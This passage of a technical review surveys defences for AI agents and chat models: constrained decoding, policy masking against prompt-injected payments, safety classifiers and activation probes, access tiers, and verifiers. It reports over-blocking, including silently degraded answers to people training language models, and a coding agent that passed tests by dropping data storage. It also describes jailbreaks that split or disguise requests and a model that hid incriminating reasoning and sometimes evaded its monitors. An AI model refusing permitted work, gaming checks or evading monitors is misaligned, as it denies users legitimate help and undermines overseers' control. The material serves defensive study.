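The mask has no effect on the first token, because one saved account begins with DE and another with FR. After FR, the mask allows only 40. The attacker therefore gets no money, however persuasive the email is.

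The mask guarantees that the output has the right form and that the recipient is on the list, but not that the account belongs to the supplier. In this example, the money has an 80% chance of going to FR-40, which might be the user's landlord. A check at the tool call would have refused the payment to FR-99 and recorded the attempt, whereas the mask turns the attempt into a valid payment to the wrong person. The grammar could also accept an answer such as "none of these", but the model would still have to choose it.

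Even the guarantee about form can fail. Dang and colleagues point out that a model can keep opening brackets, each one permitted, until it reaches its length limit with none closed. To prevent this, they developed a stricter mask that permits a token only if the output can still be completed within the remaining length.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable outputs. The deceived model gives DE-11 a probability of 12% (0.20 × 0.60), and DE-27 and FR-40 4% each. If the software drew whole account numbers from the model and discarded any that weren't on the list, the results would keep those proportions, at 60%, 20% and 20%. Masking one token at a time gives 15%, 5% and 80%. The mask allows FR because a valid account begins that way, even though the model would rarely have finished it validly.

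Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, measured this distortion with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the model's own distribution over valid outputs, and Q is the distribution that masking produces. For the three accounts, the divergence is 0.83 with natural logarithms. Across the 14 grammars, the divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged about 0.16, so the distortion depends heavily on the grammar.

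Their correction, SHIM, multiplies the probability of each permitted token by an estimate of how likely the model is to finish validly after it. In the example, the exact factors would be 0.80 for DE and 0.05 for FR, which would restore the 60%, 20% and 20%. SHIM learns its estimates once per grammar from 1,000 sample outputs. It reduced the average divergence to about 0.04, and its simpler version took no longer than plain masking. An older method based on repeated sampling took more than five times as long as masking. Within the number of samples the researchers allowed, its output was also further from the model's distribution. SHIM makes the output match that distribution more closely, which is useful only if the probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs are sound.

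### Valid calls with wrong contents

A grammar can also make a model's answers worse. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of asking for JSON, a common format for structured data, separately from the effect of enforcing it. The table shows accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems, averaged over five runs.

| Model | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a grammar |
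|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON made little difference, and two of the models did slightly better when asked. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points.

The errors can be hard to notice. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had the right form whether or not a grammar enforced it, but the share with the right contents fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, which a calendar would accept.

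Ray recommends letting the model work out its answer freely and imposing the format afterward. This approach is plausible, but Ray's calendar test only repackaged the unconstrained answers, which were already valid, so the result was bound to match their score of 91.5%.

Enforcing an output format can make even a large model less accurate. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that first-attempt accuracy for Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% under enforced JSON. A weaker model that failed every task without enforcement reached 75% with it. Enforcement helps most when a model often gets the format wrong. For tool calls, Verma found that enforcement changed nothing for two models whose calls were already valid. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

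### Speed

A simple implementation would test the whole vocabulary against the grammar before every token. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that work in *XGrammar-2*. For each point in the grammar, their engine stores which tokens are always or never acceptable, and it checks only the remaining tokens as the model writes. It also reuses these results between requests that offer different sets of tools. They report almost no added delay, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, include the engine.

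Verma measured a somewhat larger slowdown on a recent version of vLLM, where enforcing JSON slowed output by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Other setups are much slower, and *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports responses that took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with plain prompting. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) comes close to unconstrained speed but has to process each grammar in advance, which is worthwhile only if an operator uses the grammar often enough. With a good engine, reduced accuracy is therefore a bigger concern than slower output.

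### Masking calls that break a policy

A list of accounts is a very simple policy. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply masking to whole workflows, such as a travel manual that requires employees to check the distance before booking. A model translates the manual into formal rules once, in advance. While the agent works, MENTOR masks tool names and argument values that would break a rule at that point. It also raises the probability of calls that advance the task. For a token t, before rescaling:

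- p̃(t) = 0 if the token leads only to forbidden calls
- p̃(t) = p(t) + ηb if it continues a useful call
- p̃(t) = p(t) otherwise

Here η sets the strength of the push, and b grows for as long as the agent puts off the useful call.

MENTOR still checks the finished call, because the mask treats each argument separately. Suppose a policy allows payments of up to 900 euros to one supplier and up to 100 euros to another. The mask would let through a payment of 900 euros to the second supplier, because that supplier and that amount are each acceptable on their own. The check blocks this call and returns instructions for what the agent should do instead.

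Anand and colleagues also tested this feedback without any masking. The table shows how often all five attempts at a task succeeded, across 51 banking tasks from the AgentOrca benchmark.

| Agent model | No MENTOR | Feedback only | Feedback and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Feedback alone did better with all four models, and did so on the benchmark's healthcare tasks too. Masking was more useful on another benchmark, where Llama 3.1 often failed to act on the feedback. Masking raised Llama's success rate there from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Anand and colleagues warn that masking can push a model into unexpected output if the mask doesn't fit the model's own format for tool calls. Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents a model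 usually can't add it on its own.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and refines it over a series of steps. At each step it predicts every position at once, keeps some predictions and revises the rest later. In masked diffusion, positions start blank and normally stay fixed once filled. In uniform diffusion, they start as random tokens and can change repeatedly. Working on many positions at once makes these models fast. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), the commercial model Mercury produces more than 1,000 tokens per second for each user.

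Ordinary masking doesn't work for diffusion language models, because there is no finished text to the left of each token. DE may be an acceptable first token and 40 an acceptable second token, but a model that picks both at the same step writes DE-40, which isn't on the list of allowed outputs. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this by calculating probabilities for complete valid sequences. On 200 tool-calling tasks, the method raised accuracy from 67.5% to 79.2% and took 4% longer. The constraint helped because these models often choose the right function but get the format wrong.

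### CoDA

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, use this kind of decoding to enforce a security policy. Their system, CoDA, takes a policy written before the agent has read any outside text. It repeats four operations at every step:

1. The model predicts the whole output.
2. CoDA finds the parts that the policy governs, such as the tool name and the recipient.
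3. It removes values that the policy forbids and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model's prediction, as measured by KL divergence.
4. The model continues from the corrected prediction.

CoDA stores the permitted values as a tree of token sequences, so it can permit DE-11 and FR-40 without also permitting DE-40. If it corrects a tool name, it can also reopen the arguments, which the model may have written for a different tool.

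Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo with DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google. The attacks adapted to the agent's behavior, with up to 100 attempts per scenario. The ranges cover policies written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, expert policy | Attack success, model's policy | Utility, no policy | Utility, expert policy | Utility, model's policy |
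|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 48.1–51.9% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 45.8–54.2% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 60.0–65.7% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% | 50.7–54.9% |

Attack success under the expert policies was also 0% with a second diffusion model, LLaDA-2 Mini. A model drafted these policies, and people then checked and revised them over several rounds, partly using test results. Cardei and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound. The results show that CoDA reliably enforces a good policy, but a company using it would still have to write that policy.

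A gap in the policy probably explains at least some of the Banking breaches. In Banking, CoDA can take permitted recipients from the user's request or existing account records, but not from a file the agent reads during the task. If it finds no permitted value, it leaves the recipient unrestricted, so an assistant asked to pay a new supplier's invoice could pay anyone. In Travel and Workspace, CoDA instead withholds a tool until it has a permitted value, and no attack succeeded there. Banking utility was lower under the expert policies than under the models' policies, so the expert policies may have stopped some attacks by blocking tools the tasks needed.

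A guardrail built by prompting the model Qwen3 let through 6.3% of the Banking attacks, fewer than CoDA did with any of the model-written policies. In Slack, the guardrail let through 4.8% of attacks, while CoDA let through none.

With the expert policies, the average Slack task took about as long as it did without a policy, but the average Workspace task took 18.6 seconds instead of 6.3. Enforcing the same policy only at the last step was faster in three of the four environments, but it lowered utility in all four, and in Banking the agent completed no tasks. Correcting the output early lets the model adjust the rest of the call. But last-step correction is a weak baseline because it changes the call without telling the agent why. A tool-call check that refuses the call and explains why would be a better comparison, especially since feedback alone worked so well in MENTOR.

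## Screening text during generation, and access by type of user

Constrained decoding needs a grammar that defines every acceptable output, and nobody can write one that permits chemistry lessons but excludes directions for making a weapon. For free text, developers instead train classifiers, models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. A classifier can score an answer as the model writes it and stop the answer partway.

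Screening of this kind also addresses a different threat from the one in the invoice example, where an attacker misled an honest user's assistant. It mainly guards against users who want dangerous help and try to jailbreak the model, which means using unusual prompts to get past its safeguards. Often there is no tool call to check, because the answer itself is harmful.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

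Let x be the user's question and y₁…yₜ the tokens the model has written so far. The classifier repeatedly estimates

P(harmful | x, y₁…yₜ)

and the software stops the answer once this score passes a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false block rate.

If the classifier detects dangerous instructions only at the fourth step, stopping the answer still leaves the user with the first three. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a partial remedy in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text, and a second check determines whether to block the answer or resume it.

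The best-documented screening system is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Its "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

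### Judging the question and the answer together

The first version used one classifier to check the question and another to check the answer without seeing the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless without the question.

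An exchange classifier replaced the question classifier. It scores the question first, then scores the answer together with the question as the answer is generated. An answer in code words is easier to recognize when the classifier also has the text that defines the code.

Disguises make the model less accurate, so its answers are less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

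To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

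| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

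The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute than the older design. The other two systems reduce compute by running the more demanding classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

### A probe on the model's activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The model has to compute them anyway, so a probe adds very little work. For token t, a linear probe calculates

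zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here hₜ holds the activations from all layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The raw score zₜ can be any number, and the second line turns it into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

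A single token can produce a high score by chance, so during training they average the raw scores over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −4. The token alone would give a probability of harm of over 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all sixteen tokens score 4, the probability is 98%. The probe therefore responds to sustained evidence, but it reacts a little later. In deployment, the software replaces the fixed window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number.

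Training also has to deal with labels that describe a whole exchange, although the probe scores every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty for errors at each token by

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ), summed over all scored tokens s

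with τ = 1 in their experiments. Tokens with high scores then dominate the training. In a harmful exchange, the probe isn't penalized much for treating the innocent opening as innocent. In a harmless one, a single confident false alarm is costly, which fits how the system works, since one flag ends the answer.

The probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, almost matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. That figure may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

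### Escalation to a larger classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange but never blocks one by itself. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5, and the software combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic to the second stage. Escalation isn't a refusal, so the probe can flag many harmless exchanges without users noticing.

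In the earlier two-stage system, the small classifier that screened all the traffic accounted for about 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four designs, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design. Anthropic estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

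Combining the probe with the larger classifier also caught more attacks than using either alone. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch some attacks the other missed. In Yang's tests of action checks, a second language-model judge also shared many of the first one's errors.

### The flag rate and the red-teaming result

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month of production traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the first version in 2025. However, their own rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%. The new system refuses about a third fewer queries than that, so most of the fall from 0.38% can't be attributed to the probe or the escalation. Two of the designs in the table refuse even fewer queries than the new system.

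Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a good result, but one success is too few to estimate a rate. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the rate measured for the older design.

The lack of a method that works on all eight questions should also be interpreted with some caution. The bounty program found none for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

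### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini. These probes score only the user's input, so they can't stop an answer that turns harmful partway through.

Google's design uses two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It sends requests with scores in between to a language model. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange but can't classify it as harmful.

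Deferring 8% of the probe's cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. Past a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

The table gives the errors of Flash, of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and of a plain linear probe that averages its scores over the whole input.

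| Test set | Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Plain linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False block rate | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions | False block rate | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks | Miss rate | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks in very long inputs | Miss rate | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss rate | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
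| Known jailbreaks | Miss rate | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | Miss rate | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The plain probe fails on long inputs because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average taken over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It handled long inputs well even though it was trained only on short ones. Training a probe directly on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

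Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid bothering ordinary users, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That choice caused some of the misses. But the selected probe missed over a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns, and the researchers write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

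### When a probe is slow or breaks

A classifier that runs during generation can delay the answer or crash. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that makes operators decide in advance what should happen in either case. The library doesn't include any trained probes.

An inline probe runs as part of generation. Generation pauses until the probe returns a result, so the probe can end the request before the next token. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue, so it can flag a problem but can't block the text.

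An operator can give an inline probe a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose what happens if the probe exceeds it or fails. A system that fails open continues without the check, which Khatri recommends for monitoring quality. A system that fails closed ends the request, which suits safety checks. An attacker who can slow the probe past its limit can get unscreened answers from a system that fails open, or block legitimate users from one that fails closed.

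After five failures in a row, a circuit breaker removes the time limit, logs a warning and returns the probe to its default mode. The library then stops substituting other verdicts for the probe's. This may not save time, because in the default mode the model waits for the probe however long it takes.

An asynchronous probe that falls behind must either lose data or slow the model down. Khatri tested this with a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model did. With the library's default setting, which discards the oldest waiting data, the probe processed 479 of 1,008 activations and generation continued at full speed. When the library had to keep all the data, the probe processed every activation, but generation speed fell by 53%. A probe that only observes can therefore miss about half of an answer under the default setting, though the library counts what it discards.

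Khatri found that eight inline probes of realistic size added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%, when running GPT-2, a very small model, on a laptop processor. Khatri makes no claim about the graphics chips that commercial services use. Those chips generate each token much faster, so the same probes would increase the time per token by a larger percentage.

Commercial services also process many users' requests together in batches. In the adapter for vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays every request in the same batch, and a stopped request produces at least one more token before it ends.

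### Why most flags are false

Even a low flag rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 500 exchanges. If it catches all ten harmful ones, then

share of flags that are correct = 10 / 500 = 2%

The other 490 flags are false. If the classifier catches only five of the ten harmful exchanges, the share of flags that are correct falls to 1%. Catching more of them can't raise that share above 2%, because there are only ten to find. At the 0.7% false block rate of Google's selected probe on ordinary coding requests, there would be about 7,000 false flags per million exchanges.

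Whether this matters depends on what a flag triggers. Mistakenly stopping an answer does limited damage, and a harmless exchange in this example has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being stopped. Closing an account or reporting a user to the police after a single flag would be wrong at least 98% of the time.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false flags occurred at random. In that case, about 4.9% of harmless users would receive at least one false flag in 100 exchanges, but only about 0.12% would receive two or more. In practice, a toxicologist or security analyst who asks about dangerous subjects all day may collect dozens, so a user's flag count partly reflects their profession.

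### Looser limits for verified users

Access tiers apply different limits to different users. OpenAI started a cybersecurity pilot in February 2026, which it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals can verify their identity on a web page, and companies can request access for a whole team (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*). By April, the company was focusing less on restricting its models and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

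SecurityBrief UK reports that the program gives approved defenders fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, but still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded a related program, Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each version answered test requests about advanced security tasks, such as bypassing a login.

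| Access | Model | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Removing the guardrails around the model made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's training must account for nearly all the refusals. A verified user who needs this kind of help therefore needs a different model as well as a looser filter. The figures don't cover routine defensive work, where Daybreak Blue may help more.

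OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model for defenders, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers have access at first, because the model could greatly strengthen attacks if the wrong people used it.

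Tiers can also make limits stricter. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company judges to be higher risk.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and initially went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security program. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology work.

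These arrangements depend on knowing who the user is, which can be difficult. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Even a verified identity is weak evidence of what someone intends to do.

### The classifier added to Fable 5

The government issued that order after learning of a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used this method to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

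According to Anthropic, the method exposed no dangerous ability unique to the model. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

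The 99% figure applies only to the method in the report. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's assessment of the report is right, coding users now face more interruptions so that the classifier can block work that other models would do anyway.

Anthropic defends the broader approach with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic believes the Amazon method got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous tasks beyond it.

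The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

### Complaints about over-blocking

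Much of the harm from these margins falls on security workers. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that filters meant to protect the public slow defenders down, while attackers use models that don't refuse. His main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. When the company tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the forensic work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and the change delayed its response.

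Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. He also argues that the restrictions used to be worth accepting because the leading models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have closed most of that gap. Anthropic's own tests partly support this, since Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, was among those that found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

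Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. It also reports that Anthropic at first silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training advanced language models. After strong criticism, Anthropic began telling these users that a weaker model was answering. Visible restrictions are less harmful than silent ones because the user knows to check the answer or go elsewhere.

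The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes Anthropic's figure that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the Constitutional Classifiers test, because a session can contain many queries. It still suggests that Fable 5's users encountered far more blocks than expected from that test.

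Anthropic says it expected the frustration and accepted it to release the model sooner for other uses. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model.

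That should mostly help people with questions about health or schoolwork. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet rely on it. The subject itself is part of the difficulty. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a question about the drug can read like a question about the venom.

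OpenAI gives defenders a similar answer. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it directs defenders to Daybreak. Both companies are in effect asking legitimate specialists to get verified. That is reasonable for a security team that can plan ahead, but it is little help to a team that encounters its first refusal during an attack.

### Splitting and disguising a task

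However well a filter is trained, a user can obtain a forbidden result by asking for permitted pieces and combining them, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship*. Suppose a harmful task breaks down into ten questions that students or engineers also ask for good reasons. A filter that checks one request at a time must treat every user the same way, so it must either block the honest users too or allow the whole task.

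Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The argument relies on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects, so an attacker can hide a prompt's meaning in a puzzle that the model can solve and the filter can't.

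The proof shows that some models can be attacked this way, but not that every deployed model can. In Anthropic's tests, disguise reduced accuracy, which suggests that attackers who use strong disguises get worse answers in practice. Part of the argument also does not apply to probes, because a probe uses the model's activations after the model has interpreted the prompt. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible, but Khatri describes the resistance of probes to deliberate attack as unknown, and Google's results against adaptive attacks were poor.

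Models can also disguise their own text. OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stops activity that seems unauthorized. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall, so the tests show its capability rather than its usual behavior.

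Monitoring across many requests is the most direct way to counter splitting, where a user divides a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A system that considers an account's whole history can recognize the plan behind ten such questions, and it can answer one of them for one user while refusing it for another. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context from several conversations better, and that its monitoring of high-risk users takes more into account. It has not published a miss rate for these measures.

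Longer histories also give the classifier more harmless text to misclassify and require the company to retain and analyze more of what its users write. The method works only on requests that one company can link to each other. An attacker can divide the questions among several accounts or companies' models, and send the most revealing one to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider is monitoring.

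## Checking that an answer is correct before it is used

The harness can hold an answer until a verifier, a check on whether the answer is correct, accepts it. Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant how much they still owe the supplier, and it gives the wrong total. A classifier that screens for harmful text won't stop this answer, which is wrong but not harmful. A check at the tool call won't stop it either, because every call the assistant made was permitted.

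### What a pass establishes

Four kinds of verifier are common. The table shows how each would work if the assistant wrote a short program to add up the unpaid invoices.

| Verifier | What it does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a formal proof about the program | The program meets its written specification for every input the proof covers |
| Test suite | Runs the program on chosen invoices and compares the totals | The program gives the expected totals for those invoices |
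| Consistency check | Has the model answer several times and compares the answers | The model tends to give this answer |
| Judging model | Asks a model whether the program is right | That model considers it right |

Only a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* adds that a proof that a program is incorrect is also useful, because it gives a concrete case in which the program breaks its specification. A model may write a correct program and fail to prove it, so a missing proof is not evidence of a mistake. Models still pass tests far more often than they can supply proofs, so a harness that always required a proof would reject a lot of correct work.

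Tests can miss even a gross failure if nobody thought to test for it. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a database that passed its tests after a coding agent made it six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data.

### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Let p be the model's accuracy, b the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the terms used for other checks, a is the miss rate and 1 − b is the false block rate. A share pb of all answers is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted, so

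share of accepted answers that are correct = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly (p = 0.7), and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers (b = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (a = 0.2). Of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct, and the verifier accepts 665 of them. It also accepts 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 665 of the 725 accepted answers are correct, or 91.7%. If the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers instead, the share falls to 84.7%.

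The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on the verifier. If a model is right only 10% of the time, a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones will accept 95 right answers and 180 wrong ones per 1,000, so only 34.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. An operator therefore can't apply a reliability figure measured on easy tasks to hard ones.

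Checking can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, especially when there is no second attempt. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied an agent that repairs real software issues, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per issue and a fixed threshold, the judge reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct repairs.

### Trying again until something passes

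A harness can respond to a rejection by asking the model for another answer. Let s = pb + (1 − p)a be the chance that the verifier accepts a given answer. If the harness stops at the first accepted answer and allows N tries, the chance that it ends with a right one is

pb × (1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹) = (pb / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Dividing by it leaves pb / s, the same share as before, whatever N is. More tries produce more accepted answers but not more reliable ones. For the verifier with a = 0.2, the outcomes are:

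| Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| No limit | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

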